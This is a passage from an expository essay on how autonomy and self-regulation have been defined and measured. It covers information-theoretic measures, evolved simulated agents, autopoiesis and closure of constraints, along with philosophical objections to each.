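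Steels relates intelligence to whether a system's behaviour contributes to its self-maintenance, which suggests a different standard. Ashby intended his essential variables to be tied to self-maintenance in animals, but the homeostat had only stand-ins for such variables. He could have moved the limits on its needles without harming the machine, whereas changing the temperature at which a person starts to sweat would not make a body temperature of 45 °C safe.

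## Is autonomy a matter of how much is determined from inside?

Treating autonomy as a matter of degree is one way to describe mixed cases such as the homeostat, which selected its own connections by standards that Ashby set. A system would be more autonomous the more its own state, rather than its surroundings, determines what it does next. Researchers have proposed several measures of this kind, which one can test by checking whether their results for simple devices make sense.

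### What a system's own state adds to a prediction

Bertschinger, Olbrich and colleagues (2008) made a tentative proposal in *Autonomy: an information theoretic perspective*. Suppose an observer tries to predict a system's next state from the history of its environment, and then tries again knowing the system's present state as well. On their proposal, the system is autonomous to the extent that this extra knowledge improves the prediction. If S is the system's present state, S′ its next state and E the history of the environment, the measure is

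A = H(S′ given E) − H(S′ given E and S)

H is entropy, the standard measure of uncertainty. Its unit is the bit, which is the uncertainty about a fair coin before it lands.

*Formal approaches to a definition of agents* (2017) calls the quantity H(S′ given E) non-heteronomy, since heteronomy means rule by something else. It is high when the environment leaves the system's next state open. The subtraction also requires self-determination, meaning that the system's own state must settle what the environment leaves open. Without the subtraction, a device that tossed a coin at every step would count as highly autonomous. It should not, because, as Farnsworth (2018) explains in *How Organisms Gained Causal Independence and How It Might Be Quantified*, an action caused by a random event inside an organism cannot properly be attributed to the organism.

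The table compares four rules for the next state of a device whose state S and input E are each either 0 or 1. A coin toss picks the starting state, and a fresh toss picks each input. XOR gives 1 if its two values differ and 0 if they are the same. All figures are in bits. The last column instead gives how much the input adds about the next state for an observer who already knows the current state.

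| Next state | Uncertainty given E | Uncertainty given E and S | A | What E adds once S is known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| E | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| S XOR E | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| NOT S | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| A new coin toss | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The device that copies its input and the coin-tosser both get 0 bits, as they should. But the XOR device and the NOT device both get 1 bit, the highest score possible for a device with two states. A change of input always changes what the XOR device does next, while the NOT device switches between 0 and 1 whatever its input. So A cannot distinguish a system that responds to its surroundings in its own way from one that is unaffected by them. A pedestrian who walks at the same pace through red and green lights might well score higher than one who looks at the lights, but is not more autonomous.

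The last column does separate the two devices, so one could require a high score in both columns, but autonomy would then no longer be simply a matter of how much comes from inside. The requirement would also be very easy to meet. The XOR device, which has nothing resembling a goal, gets the maximum score in both columns with a single gate and one bit of memory.

The scores also depend on what the observer knows. If the observer knows that the NOT device started at 0 and has counted its steps, the observer can predict its next state with certainty without looking at its present one, so A falls to 0. The same happens to the XOR device if the observer knows its starting state and every input since.

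### Two lamps that flash together

Bertschinger and his colleagues recommend A only when the system cannot influence its environment. When the system fully controls its environment, they recommend A*, which leaves out the environment and measures how well the system's present state predicts its next one.

The choice of formula matters, for example, when two lamps flash on and off in step and the left-hand lamp is the system under study. If the right lamp controls the left, A gives the correct score of 0 bits, whereas A* gives 1 bit because the left lamp's state predicts its own next state. If the left lamp controls the right, A is still 0, because the left lamp's state adds no information to the right lamp's, but the correct score is now the 1 bit given by A*. The observer's records are identical in both cases, so the observer must already know which lamp is in control to choose the right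 formula.

Bertschinger and colleagues therefore define a causal version for systems whose internal connections are known. With the lamps, this means holding the right one off and seeing whether the left one keeps flashing. But they acknowledge that even the causal version is problematic when system and environment act synergetically, meaning that neither alone determines the result. *The Information Theory of Individuality* (Krakauer, Bertschinger and colleagues, 2014) gives XOR as the standard example. Knowing only the current state of the system, or only that of the environment, leaves the next state of an XOR device at even odds, while knowing both settles it, so the result can't be divided into a share due to each.

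It makes sense to assign each influence a share of the outcome when the influences add up, as the thermostat's setting and the weather do in determining the heated room's temperature. But the setting's share is the same whether a householder, a manufacturer or another part of the thermostat chose it.

The neuroscientist Anil Seth proposed a related measure, G-autonomy, in *Measuring Autonomy by Multivariate Autoregressive Modelling* (2007), and developed it in *Measuring autonomy and emergence via Granger causality* (2010). The "G" refers to Granger causality, in which one variable counts as a cause of another if its past helps to predict the other. An investigator fits one regression that predicts a variable from the past of its environment, and a second that also uses the variable's own past. G-autonomy compares the errors of the two regressions, usually by taking the logarithm of the ratio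 of their variances. If including the variable's own past cuts the error variance from 4 to 1, the score is ln 4, or about 1.4. In Seth's simulation of predators and prey, evolutionary adaptation increased autonomy by this measure.

Seth's method is practical because it needs only records of how variables change over time. For normally distributed variables, it is closely tied to the information-theoretic approach, as Barnett, Barrett and Seth showed in *Granger causality and transfer entropy are equivalent for Gaussian variables*. The on-off devices are not normally distributed, and linear regression gives odd results for them. The XOR device responds to its surroundings, but it gets the lowest possible score, 0, because neither S nor E correlates with its next state and its own past therefore seems useless. The NOT device does not respond to its surroundings, but it gets the highest possible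 score because its past predicts its future without error, which makes the ratio infinite.

All these measures also require someone to decide where the system ends. If an observer counts both lamps as the system, A* is 1 bit whichever lamp is in control. In the 2020 version of their paper, Krakauer and his colleagues look for a way to test whether a boundary is justifiable. *Information dynamics and the emergence of high-order individuality in ecosystems* applies their idea to groups of species. A group counts as an individual if it predicts its own future better than any of its parts does and if adding anything else makes the prediction worse. A theory of self-regulation needs a boundary that the investigator does not choose, and this test would provide one. But it would not identify systems with goals of their own, since a good clock seems to pass it.

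### Ninety-seven agents on a path

In *Quantifying the Autonomy of Structurally Diverse Automata*, Albantakis (2021) compared many of the proposed measures on one set of simulated agents. Each agent had a network of on-off elements, at most four of them hidden, and had to follow a path where symbols marked the left and right turns. In one version of the task, 0 always meant left and 1 always meant right. In two harder versions, the meanings changed at random between trials, so an agent could do well by working out the current meanings and remembering them.

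Fifty populations evolved separately for each version. Of the 150 agents that Albantakis took from the final generations, 97 completed every training path: 50 from the easy version and 31 and 16 from the two harder ones. All 97 also completed two new paths. Their wiring varied a good deal. In some networks the hidden elements formed loops with one another, while in others signals ran only forward, apart from single elements that fed back on themselves.

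To calculate A, Albantakis used the agent's last four sensor readings as the history of the environment. Agents from the easy version scored close to 0 bits, and agents from the harder versions scored about 1 bit. That bit was probably the agent's memory of which symbol meant which turn. Within each version, the scores hardly differed even though the agents were wired differently, so in this experiment A measured what the task required and very little about how an agent did it.

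The bit had also come from outside, since an agent picked it up on the path earlier in the trial. Albantakis notes that the score might fall to zero if the calculation covered more of the past. Bertschinger described a close relationship between autonomy and memory in a 2009 research summary for the Max Planck Society, but it is hard to decide which memories count. If the calculation includes only the present weather, a stone is slightly autonomous, because its present temperature helps to predict its next one. With a longer weather record, the stone's score falls to zero. But a complete record of a woman's past would include her French lessons, so her knowledge of French would count as the environment's contribution.

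Albantakis points out that, with a long enough history, A may capture only random noise from the system's own parts. If a machine had tossed a coin and stored the result, that result would then contribute to its autonomy, but nothing it had learned would. She argues that memory frees a system from its immediate surroundings and should not be discounted altogether. That is sensible, but counting memory weakens the measure as a test of who set a goal. Once the production manager's telephone call is too far back for the calculation to include, the pressure that the worker at the steam valve remembers counts as the worker's own contribution.

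Albantakis also calculated causal versions, which are based on what a network would do from every state an experimenter could put it in. These scores varied considerably between agents that did the same task equally well. Another measure, how far the hidden elements rather than the sensors directly caused an agent's movements, also varied widely and did not vary with the other proposed measures of autonomy. One agent's hidden elements did much to cause its movements, although its network determined little of its own next state and had no integrated group of elements. The hidden elements did little to cause the movements of another agent, whose network determined more of its own next state.

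She sorts the measures by three questions: how far a system determines its own states, how separate it is from its environment, and how far its internal mechanisms cause its actions. An agent can score high on one and low on another, so "how much comes from inside" has no single answer even for a network of about ten elements. She also warns that measures of informational closure may give similar results for a unified system and a collection of independent modules. The measure A has a similar weakness. One NOT device scores 1 bit, and two unconnected NOT devices treated as one system score 2, so attaching an unconnected clock to a robot could raise the robot's measured autonomy.

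### An instruction from inside

Connecting the clock to the robot does not obviously help. *How (Not) to Model Autonomous Behaviour* (Di Paolo and Iizuka, 2007) describes a simulated agent that in effect takes its goals from such a clock. The simulation adapts an experiment by the cognitive scientist Randall Beer, in which circles and diamonds fall towards an agent that can move left or right. In the adapted version, an external on-off signal sets which shape the agent should catch. When the signal is 0, the agent should catch circles and avoid diamonds, and when it is 1, the agent should do the opposite. The best evolved agents could do either on demand, with success rates of over 85%.

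At this stage the goal is set from outside, like a thermostat's. Di Paolo and Iizuka then added a circuit of two artificial neurons to supply the signal. The circuit oscillates while nothing is in view. When a falling object activates the visual sensors, the circuit settles at a high or low value, depending on where it was in its cycle, and that value becomes the signal. The agent now sometimes catches a circle and sometimes avoids one, so an observer might call it capricious.

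They had three reasons for making the signal depend on both the circuit's phase and the object's timing. A system driven by its surroundings is clearly not autonomous. They argue that a system controlled by one of its own parts is not autonomous either, because it is still controlled. And a system that ignores its surroundings, like the NOT device, "has nothing to determine itself against".

A measure such as A gives this agent a higher score if the observer counts the oscillator as part of the system, even though the wiring is the same. If the oscillator is outside the boundary, its signal is an input that the agent follows. If it is inside, its phase is part of the system's state and can add up to 1 bit of information about which shape the agent will pursue.

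Di Paolo and Iizuka reject the agent as a model of autonomy for a similar reason. The oscillator could just as well be in another room, sending its signal by remote control. They call the design homuncular, after the homunculus, an imaginary little person in the head who does the thinking for the larger one. The rest of the agent is still controlled by commands, which now come from a module instead of a human operator.

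The objection cannot be only that the oscillator could sit in another room. A surgeon might in principle move part of a patient's brain to another room and keep it connected by radio. If every signal arrived on time, the patient would carry on as before, and few people would conclude that the patient had been controlled from outside all along. The oscillator differs from the relocated brain tissue because the rest of the agent has so little effect on it. The agent's movements change what its sensors detect, and so can change the oscillator's timing, but success or failure as such makes no difference. If the agent missed every diamond it tried to catch, the oscillator would still keep setting it to catch diamonds. By contrast, the kitten by the fire drops a way of behaving that gets it burned.

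Di Paolo and Iizuka extend their objection to more sophisticated designs with no separate module, and conclude that autonomy is not a function that a system performs. The image of the other room does not support this extension, because nobody could move a goal-setting process spread through the whole network without moving the network too. Their other reason is stronger here. The agent is "a system by convention", because its designers decided what belongs to it, and spreading the oscillator more widely would not change that.

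### A preference without a module

Their alternative starts from how people move between activities. Someone absorbed in hammering a nail ignores most distractions. But people do not always go straight from one goal to the next. In Di Paolo and Iizuka's example, a reader puts down a page and looks around the desk aimlessly. A car horn makes the reader glance out of the window, notice that the garden needs work and decide to go and do it. A few minutes earlier the horn would have had no effect. Evolved robots usually lack such open periods because selection favours controllers that reach a target reliably. Many of these robots hover around the target afterwards.

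*Toward Spinozist Robotics* (Iizuka and Di Paolo, 2007) describes a simulated robot with two wheels, sensors for two kinds of light, A and B, and a network of ten neurons. Each internal neuron has two ranges of firing rate, one associated with approaching light A and the other with approaching light B. While a neuron's rate is inside either range, its incoming connections stay the same. When the rate is outside both ranges, the connections change in the direction that brings it back. This is a form of Ashby's ultrastability with two regions of stability instead of one.

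During evolution, agents did well if they approached the correct light and kept their neurons in the corresponding ranges. Sometimes only one light was present, and sometimes the wrong light was also present but blinking. Iizuka and Di Paolo then tested one successful agent in a new situation, where both lights were steady and nothing marked either as correct.

Iizuka and Di Paolo presented 100 pairs of lights, A and B, in random positions. The agent ignored the first pair while its connections settled, and then regularly went to one light or the other. It chose B for about the first 25 presentations and A for about the next 35, and it switched four times over the whole run. When they froze the connections after the 20th or the 50th presentation, the agent kept its current preference for the rest of the run.

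To find out what sustained a preference, they interfered with the lights during the 50th presentation, while the agent was heading for A. If they swapped the two lights early, the agent turned and followed A to its new position, but if they swapped them late, when it was already close to where B now appeared, it went to B. In another test, the agent did not go to B when they removed A early in the approach and put B in its place, even though it had evolved to approach any light that appeared alone.

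In the most informative test, Iizuka and Di Paolo copied the agent's state at four moments in the run and restarted the agent many times from each copy, with the lights at different angles. From its state at the 20th presentation, the agent went to B almost wherever the lights were, and from its state at the 50th, it nearly always went to A. They call the agent committed in such periods. From its states at the 25th and 95th, its choice depended on where the lights were, and they call the agent open in periods like these.

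The surroundings also helped cause the agent's changes of preference. With lights in random positions, the agent changed preference 1.16 times per 100 presentations, averaged over 100 runs. When each new pair appeared at the same angles to the agent's heading, the rate fell to 0.25. The run with four changes was therefore probably unusual. Since Iizuka and Di Paolo analysed only one agent, their results show that a network can form preferences this way, but not how often networks would do so.

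Di Paolo and Iizuka conclude that it is a mistake to ask how much of an autonomous system's behaviour comes from inside, because internal and external factors always produce behaviour together. A change in either can matter more or less, and they expect an autonomous system to move between periods of commitment and openness.

They are right to reject a single overall share, but their test still compares internal and external influence, one moment at a time. At the 20th presentation, the agent's state predicts its choice almost perfectly and the positions of the lights add almost nothing to the prediction, but by the 25th they add a great deal. An average over the whole run would hide this change. An agent that ignored the lights' positions for 50 presentations and then relied on them for 50 could get the same average as one that gave them moderate weight throughout and never committed to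 anything.

The capricious catcher of circles and diamonds would probably pass the same test. While nothing is in view, a small difference in when the next object appears can change which shape the agent goes for. Once the oscillator has settled, moving the object a little should not change the choice. That agent would also alternate between open and committed periods, but faster. So the alternation does not explain why an oscillator is a bad model of autonomy and a pair of stable regions a better one.

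### Can anyone test for the right organisation?

Di Paolo and Iizuka argue that autonomy is a property of how a system is organised, not of what it does. They do not claim that the light-seeking agent is autonomous. They chose the two ranges of firing rate arbitrarily, and the ranges never change with the agent's experience. Light matters to the agent only because selection made it matter, whereas an animal looks for food because its metabolism needs it. Iizuka and Di Paolo write elsewhere that the agent switches between goals that somebody else provided.

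They also don't think that a designer makes a system more autonomous simply by doing less. They describe a robot that had to learn whether a light marked its goal or stood far from it. When Elio Tuci and colleagues rewarded robots only for reaching the goal, evolution produced robots that ignored the light, for instance by always going left, and succeeded half the time. The researchers then temporarily rewarded approaching the light. This extra interference produced robots that could learn what the light meant, so a designer can contribute more without the system contributing less.

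Without a test of its own, "organisation" is only a name for whatever the systems that theorists already consider autonomous have in common. One possible test, though too strict, is whether a system has no single part that sets its goal. The agent with the oscillator fails, because an experimenter can make it catch diamonds by holding the oscillator's signal at 1. The light-seeking agent was designed to have no part that stands for its preference, although Di Paolo and Iizuka had not yet tried adding noise to its neurons or damaging them. An animal whose hunger depended on one spot in its brain would also fail, even though hunger is among the best examples of a goal that belongs to an animal.

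Another test is whether the results of pursuing a goal affect the part that selects goals. If an experimenter made an agent fail repeatedly while keeping the timing of its sensor signals the same, the oscillator would be unaffected. In the light-seeking agent, behaviour that pushes neurons out of their ranges changes the connections, which may change its preference. This test explains what is wrong with the oscillator better than the other room does, and it can be applied without first deciding which agent is autonomous. But the homeostat also passes, even though Ashby chose its limits.

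Farnsworth suggests that Φ, the measure of integration from integrated information theory, might quantify an organism's causal independence even if the theory is wrong about consciousness. The oscillator's two neurons affect each other and send a signal to the rest of the network, which sends none directly back. By a measure like Φ, they might form their own group, which would support treating them as a separate controller. However, Farnsworth thinks autonomy requires an internal goal as well as a self-sustaining organisation, because a whirlpool maintains its own form as long as energy flows through it but has no goal. This requirement brings back the question of what makes a goal internal.

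Di Paolo and Iizuka's own criterion for autonomy is operational closure and precariousness, which together imply that a system's processes depend on one another and would run down if separated. An experimenter can check this by isolating a part and seeing whether it runs down. A liver cell dies when it loses its blood supply, but the oscillator would go on oscillating with the rest of the agent deleted, and the light-seeking agent's body and wiring would last just as long whichever light it preferred.

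## Must an autonomous system produce itself?

In the *Critique of Judgment* (1790), Immanuel Kant contrasted a watch with an organism. One wheel of a watch moves another but does not make it, and the watch cannot replace a missing wheel or mend itself. A tree grows its own leaves, and the leaves in turn keep the tree alive. Kant concluded that the parts of an organism produce one another, so the organism is both cause and effect of itself. Some later theories of autonomy make this a requirement, holding that a system follows its own law only if it also keeps itself in existence. Di Paolo and Iizuka's light-seeking agent does not meet this requirement.

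### How a cell makes itself

In the early 1970s the Chilean biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela proposed that all living things share one kind of organisation, whatever they are made of. They called it autopoiesis, from the Greek for "self" and "production". Whitaker's *Encyclopaedia Autopoietica* (2003) quotes Maturana as recalling that he thought of the word during a conversation about Don Quixote's choice between praxis, the path of arms, and poiesis, the path of letters.

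Varela (1997), in *Patterns of Life*, defines an autopoietic system as a network of processes that build and break down components. The components must continually regenerate the network that produces them, and they must set the system apart as a distinct unit in the space where they exist. A car factory meets neither condition, because the cars it makes don't rebuild the factory or form its walls. Maturana and Varela called a system allopoietic, or other-producing, if it produces something different from itself.

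A bacterium is Varela's simplest example of autopoiesis. Sugar and other nutrients enter through its membrane. Enzymes, the cell's catalysts, extract energy from them and turn them into building materials, including fatty molecules that replace those in the membrane that have broken down. The cell's materials change constantly in this way, but their pattern stays the same. The membrane keeps the enzymes and half-finished products together. Without it, they would drift apart in the surrounding water and the reactions would stop, including those that make the membrane.

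Varela, Maturana and Ricardo Uribe simulated a minimal self-producing system in 1974. Particles of raw material and a few catalysts move at random on a two-dimensional grid. The catalysts turn raw material into links, which can join into chains, and sometimes a chain closes into a loop around a catalyst. Raw material can pass through the loop, but links hardly can and catalysts cannot. When a link in the loop decays, one of the loose links trapped inside can fill the gap.

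In *Genealogies of organizational closure*, a review of the many notions of closure, Rubin, Roli and colleagues (2026) point out that the essential catalysts in this simulation came from outside. Unlike a real bacterium, which also makes its own enzymes, the simulated cell makes its boundary but not the catalysts the boundary depends on, so it only partly meets Varela's definition.

Varela leaves reproduction out of the definition, because a thing has to exist as a unit before it can reproduce. This seems right, since a mule is alive even though it is usually sterile. Ashby's homeostat was not self-producing, because it selected among its connections but made none of its parts. Bich and Arnellos, in *Autopoiesis, Autonomy and Organizational Biology*, consider the autopoietic approach radically incompatible with Ashby's, although early statements of autopoietic theory referred to his concept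 of ultrastability.

### Self-law and external law

In *Principles of Biological Autonomy* (1979), Varela took autonomy literally, as self-law, and contrasted it with allonomy, or external law, which he equated with control. He also defined autonomy more broadly than autopoiesis. As Whitaker explains, an autonomous system needs a closed organisation, but only an autopoietic system must also produce its own components. Varela's followers therefore count nervous systems and immune systems as autonomous. On this view, an autonomous system doesn't have to literally produce itself, as long as its processes sustain one another.

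Varela thought that the same system could often be described either as an input-output system or as an autonomous one, depending on what the observer needed. A brewer can treat yeast as a device that takes in sugar and produces alcohol. A cell biologist can treat the same yeast as a network of reactions that keeps the cell going, with alcohol as waste. Both descriptions are accurate. But whatever the observer needs, the second kind of description would be false of the brewer's thermometer, because nothing the thermometer does helps to keep it in existence.

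### Closure and precariousness

Operational closure requires each process in a system to depend on another process in that system. Varela's phrase that the processes "recursively depend on each other" implies that each process also supports another. Sunlight supports the algae in a pond but does not depend on them, so it is outside their closed network. The heat a bacterium loses to the water depends on the bacterium's reactions but supports none of them, so it is outside the bacterium's network. Closure therefore provides a boundary that the investigator does not simply choose, which most of the measures of autonomy lacked.

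The terminology is unsettled. Varela first used the term "organizational closure", but he and Maturana later preferred "operational closure". In *Embodied cognition and circular causality*, Vernon, Lowe and colleagues (2015) reserve "organizational closure" for closed systems that also produce or construct themselves.

Closure alone does not make a system's existence depend on its organisation. Two clocks that correct each other's time form a loop, but each would go on ticking without the other. Precariousness adds this dependence: without the organisation that links them, the component processes would run down. A toy model of a cell shows what this means. Let x be the amount of working membrane and y the amount of working metabolism. At each step, each loses half of itself and gains half the amount of the other:

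next x = x/2 + y/2

next y = y/2 + x/2

If both start at 8, they stay at 8, although each loses and regains 4 units at every step. Suppose a drug stops metabolism from renewing the membrane, so that x halves at every step.

| Step | Membrane | Metabolism |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 | 8 |
| 1 | 4 | 8 |
| 2 | 2 | 6 |
| 3 | 1 | 4 |

The drug acts only on the membrane's renewal, but metabolism soon declines as well. Penicillin works in a roughly similar way. It stops bacteria from building their cell walls, and the whole cell dies. Varela writes in *The Creative Circle* that any unity of this kind vanishes when something interrupts its closure.

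Vernon and colleagues use "precarious" a little differently, to describe surroundings in which a system has to work to keep existing. They say living things are in this position because stronger forces around them can easily damage them and because their processes stop without a supply of energy or matter.

The theoretical biologist Robert Rosen arrived at a similar requirement in 1958, through a regress like the one Powers met with reference values. If a catalyst makes the cell's products, something has to make the catalyst, and something has to make whatever makes it. Rosen closed the regress into a circle, in which the system's own activity produces the last maker it needs. He later called this closure to efficient causation, and Rubin and colleagues regard such a circle as the most coherent meaning of organisational closure. The circle explains what keeps each part in existence, but not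 how the circle began. A new bacterium gets its first enzymes and membrane from the cell that divided to form it.

### Closure of constraints

Alvaro Moreno, Matteo Mossio and their colleagues have given the most detailed recent account. They distinguish processes from constraints. A constraint acts on a process but stays more or less unchanged during it. For example, an enzyme can speed up thousands of reactions without being used up, but it eventually breaks down and the cell has to make another. A system has closure of constraints if each of its constraints depends on others in the system to maintain it and helps to maintain others.

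A cell is open in that matter and energy flow through it, and closed in that the constraints channelling this flow maintain one another. According to the complexity theorist Stuart Kauffman, energy must be constrained to do work, and building the constraints itself takes work. Petrol that burns in an open dish only heats the air, but in a cylinder with a piston it can drive a car. The car does not use that work to build cylinders, whereas a bacterium uses much of its energy to build enzymes and membrane. A thermostat's wiring also constrains the flow of electric current, but the current does not renew the wiring.

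The investigator still has to choose a timescale. Someone studying the reactions inside a red blood cell can treat the cell as a stable constraint, while someone studying the circulation treats it as part of the flow that the arteries constrain. But the choice of timescale does not determine which constraints depend on which.

Closure also supplies a theory of biological function. On this theory, the heart's function is to pump blood because pumping helps maintain the body, which in turn maintains the heart. If the theory is right, a heart that pumps badly is malfunctioning by a standard that arises from the system's own activity rather than from a designer.

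### Constitutive and behavioural autonomy

Vernon and colleagues use a distinction between constitutive and behavioural autonomy that Froese, Virgo and Izquierdo drew in 2007. Constitutive autonomy concerns the internal processes by which a system maintains itself as a distinct entity. Behavioural autonomy concerns how far a system sets its own goals and how well it copes with uncertain surroundings without human help. Vernon and colleagues treat the two as separate axes. A rover that chose its own route and which rocks to examine would have a good deal of behavioural autonomy but no constitutive autonomy. A bacterium in a steady stream of nutrients has constitutive autonomy, though it has few decisions to make.

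They consider constitutive autonomy more fundamental, because an agent can deal with danger only if its internal organisation equips it to do so. That is true of an animal, whose own metabolism maintains its muscles and nerves. But a rover's organisation, which came from a factory, also equips it to deal with some dangers. The argument shows how the two kinds of autonomy are connected in organisms, but not that a system must have constitutive autonomy to have the other kind.

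Selecting or changing one's own reference values is a form of behavioural autonomy. Anyone who thinks that only self-producing systems can regulate themselves in this strict sense therefore needs a further argument, such as that the goals a rover selects are not really its own.

### Inputs or perturbations?

A table from Varela's 1979 book, reproduced by Whitaker, lists "input – output" under control and "perturbations – compensations" under autonomy. This can suggest that an autonomous system has no inputs or outputs.

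Things enter and leave a self-producing system even when it is described as closed, and the main theorists accept this. A bacterium starves without nutrients. Varela says that an autopoietic system depends on its physical and chemical surroundings to survive. Rubin and colleagues quote the psychologist Jean Piaget, who wrote in 1967 that an organism's closure and its openness to exchange are "not on the same plane".

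In Maturana's version of the claim, the environment triggers changes in a system but does not specify them. Villalobos and Ward (2015), in *Living Systems*, quote his example of a tape recorder. Pressing the button starts the machine but does not determine what it then does. Similarly, sugar can make a bacterium swim towards it because of how the bacterium is built, but it has no such effect on a grain of sand.

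This is reasonable to say of organisms, but the tape recorder is a machine. As Villalobos and Ward explain, Maturana held that every physical system, living or not, determines its own changes in this sense. The philosopher Evan Thompson, a leading defender of the enactive approach that grew out of Varela's work, contrasts living things with a cash machine, which he says is determined from outside. For Maturana, the customer only triggers changes in the cash machine, just as a householder who turns a thermostat's dial only triggers changes in the thermostat. The claim therefore cannot explain what organisms have that thermostats lack.

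How far a system's own structure determines its changes is also a matter of degree. In Ashby's terms, a machine's next state depends on both its present state and its input. When a tape recorder is recording, the incoming sound determines in great detail what ends up on the tape, although the machine's construction determines that the sound leaves magnetic marks and not scratches. A virus that inserts its genes into a cell likewise goes a long way towards specifying which proteins the cell will make. Calling both cases "triggering" hides how much more they specify than the press of a button does.

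A perturbation is still an input in Ashby's sense, so the contrast between perturbations and inputs is more useful for explaining what makes something count as an input. The user of a radio decides that the sound is its output and the warmth of its case is a by-product. But sugar is food for a bacterium because its metabolism uses sugar to keep the cell going, regardless of who is observing it.

### Willems's systems without assigned inputs

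In *Biological Autonomy*, Raginsky (2023) argues that researchers can use control theory to study autonomy without fixed inputs and outputs. Defenders of the enactive approach usually contrast closure with a cybernetics of inputs, outputs and feedback. Raginsky instead recommends the "behavioral approach" that the mathematician Jan Willems began to develop in the 1980s.

Willems defined a dynamical system by a set of times, a set of possible values for its variables, and a set of permitted trajectories, which he called its behaviour. A trajectory gives the value of every variable at every time. *Generativity and Interactional Effects* (2019) describes a model of this kind as an exclusion law, because it only rules out some conceivable outcomes. Willems's definition does not specify which variables are causes and which are effects.

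In the heated room example, suppose that it is 5 degrees outside and that the temperatures have settled. The room's law permits any combination in which the room is warmer than the outdoors by the amount the heater adds, such as 20 degrees with 15 from the heater, or 18.5 with 13.5. The thermostat's law, with a setting of 20 and a loop strength of 9, is that the heater adds nine degrees for every degree of shortfall. It permits 19 degrees with 9 from the heater, or 18.5 with 13.5, but not 20 with 15. When the room and thermostat are connected, only 18.5 with 13.5 satisfies both laws. The feedback formula gave the same result, but this method doesn't require calling the temperature an input or the heat an output. *Control refinement for DAE systems* (2017) defines control in this way, as restricting a system's behaviour by connecting it to another system.

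Sometimes there is no sensible way to assign inputs beforehand. *The Algebra of Open and Interconnected Systems* (2016) cites Willems's example of two water tanks with two pipes each. After connecting a pipe from one tank to a pipe from the other, the direction of flow depends on the pressures and can reverse as the water levels change. Many substances can also cross a cell membrane in either direction.

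Despite its name, the behavioral approach is not a form of behaviourism. It makes no claim about purposes, drops the division into inputs and outputs on which the behaviourist reading depends, and allows a modeller to include internal variables. *On a Canonical Distributed Controller in the Behavioral Framework* (2022) uses the term "manifest behaviour" for what remains when the modeller hides those variables. The two sealed thermostats, one that subtracts and one that looks up its responses in a table, have the same manifest behaviour, but they differ once the modeller includes the stored number 20 among the variables.

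Raginsky's proposal removes one reason for thinking that autonomy and control theory are incompatible. It doesn't by itself distinguish a cell from a heated room, since both consist of connected parts that restrict one another. To distinguish them, a modeller would also have to specify which parts keep which others in existence, which theories of closure describe. The approach also needs a list of possible outcomes at the start, which may be hard to write for a system that can produce new kinds of parts.

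### Is closure too easy to satisfy?

The philosopher Justin Garson objects that closure is too broad a criterion. He imagines a gas leak in a laboratory that knocks out any scientist who comes to seal it. The leak keeps itself going, but nobody would say it has the function of preserving itself. In panic disorder, each attack makes the sufferer more anxious, which makes another attack more likely, yet the disorder is a malfunction.

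Mossio and his colleagues can reply that a cycle is not enough for closure. Balls on a frictionless billiard table could keep hitting one another forever, but none would make or repair another. The hole in Garson's gas pipe doesn't run down by itself, and it would last just as well if no one came near it. The panic disorder is part of a living body, and they hold that no part of a larger closed system has closure in its own right.

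That last rule causes a problem if ecosystems can also have closure, as some theorists think. If a forest had full closure, a deer living in it would be part of a larger closed system and so would have no closure of its own. These theorists can avoid the problem by saying that ecosystems only tend towards closure, but then closure comes in degrees, and so, presumably, does the autonomy based on it.

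A candle flame, an example from Villalobos and Ward, is harder to exclude. Its heat melts the wax, the wax climbs the wick and turns to vapour, and the burning vapour gives off more heat. Each process depends on another, and all of them stop if someone snuffs the flame, so the flame appears to have operational closure and precariousness. Closure of constraints does better at excluding it, because the flame burns away the wick that guides the wax and never renews it. Closure may also be common in chemistry. According to Rubin and colleagues, Kauffman argued that a sufficiently diverse mixture of molecules very probably contains a set that makes all its own members, except those supplied from outside as food, through reactions that its members catalyse.

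Rider (2024), in *Closure of Constraints as a Theoretical Model*, offers another reply to Garson. Rider sees the theory as an effort to build very general models, so counterexamples don't count against it, and it should be judged by whether the models help researchers. Biologists have used it to study how breast tissue takes shape in a culture dish. This may well be the best way to judge the theory as biology. But a useful model can fit both autonomous and non-autonomous things, so the defence gives up the claim that closure distinguishes the two.

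### Does it exclude too much?

A robot that chose its goals, rewrote its rules and looked after its battery would still lack constitutive autonomy if it had come from a factory and never renewed its parts. Rubin and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about large language models. They acknowledge that these models can now act repeatedly on the results of their own actions and carry memories between tasks. But people specify the models' objectives and training, and the models' feedback loops do not rebuild the hardware and other conditions the loops depend on. The review also counts the models' dependence on outside energy against them, which is less convincing because every organism depends on outside energy too.

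Rubin and colleagues also make the stronger claim that no algorithm can fully describe closure. Part of their argument appeals to the halting problem, the result that no procedure can decide for every program whether it will ever finish. They infer that nobody can predict whether an arbitrary self-referring network will close. But people can still simulate or check a particular network without a procedure that works for all of them. If a biologist has a complete list of a cell's processes and their dependencies, a computer can check the list for closure. A better reason to deny closure to a simulated cell is that its reactions do not maintain the computer on which it runs.

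Medical implants raise a similar problem for organisms. A patient's body neither makes nor repairs a mechanical heart valve, but the valve does not make the patient less autonomous. A defender of closure can say that the rest of the body still maintains itself. But if surgeons kept replacing organs with parts that never wore out, the patient would produce less and less of their own body and might still make plans as before. If so, the ability to set goals does not consist in self-production, even if it evolved only in things that produce themselves.

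### Does closure give a system purposes?

Maturana and Varela at first held that purposes exist only in an observer's description of a living thing. In 1997 Varela still wrote that a cell acts on what is missing "so that" its identity can continue, and added that this implied "no teleology". In a 2002 paper with Andreas Weber, he treated purpose as a real feature of organisms. Gambarotto and Mossio (2022) also draw on Hegel to defend purposes that are intrinsic to living things. Maturana continued to explain an organism's behaviour by its present structure alone.

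Villalobos and Ward side with Maturana. Thompson argues that sugar has value for a bacterium because the bacterium's sensing and moving form a closed loop and its body responds to sugar but not to most other things. Villalobos and Ward reply that what an animal senses depends on how it moves, and how it moves depends on what it senses, so nothing in the loop itself makes one part the target of the rest. Responding selectively isn't enough either, since a candle flame needs oxygen and is unaffected by argon but does not value oxygen. They allow that closure and selectivity might together produce a purpose, but say that Thompson needs to explain how.

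Their argument works well against loops of sensing and moving, which run through the environment, but it is weaker against loops of production, which are less symmetrical. A bacterium rebuilds its membrane and its enzymes but does not produce the sugar around it, so the parts that the network maintains really differ from the things it only uses. That gives the bacterium a boundary and a set of conditions on which its existence depends. It doesn't follow that the bacterium has the goal of meeting those conditions. Jonas tried to supply the missing step with the idea of need.

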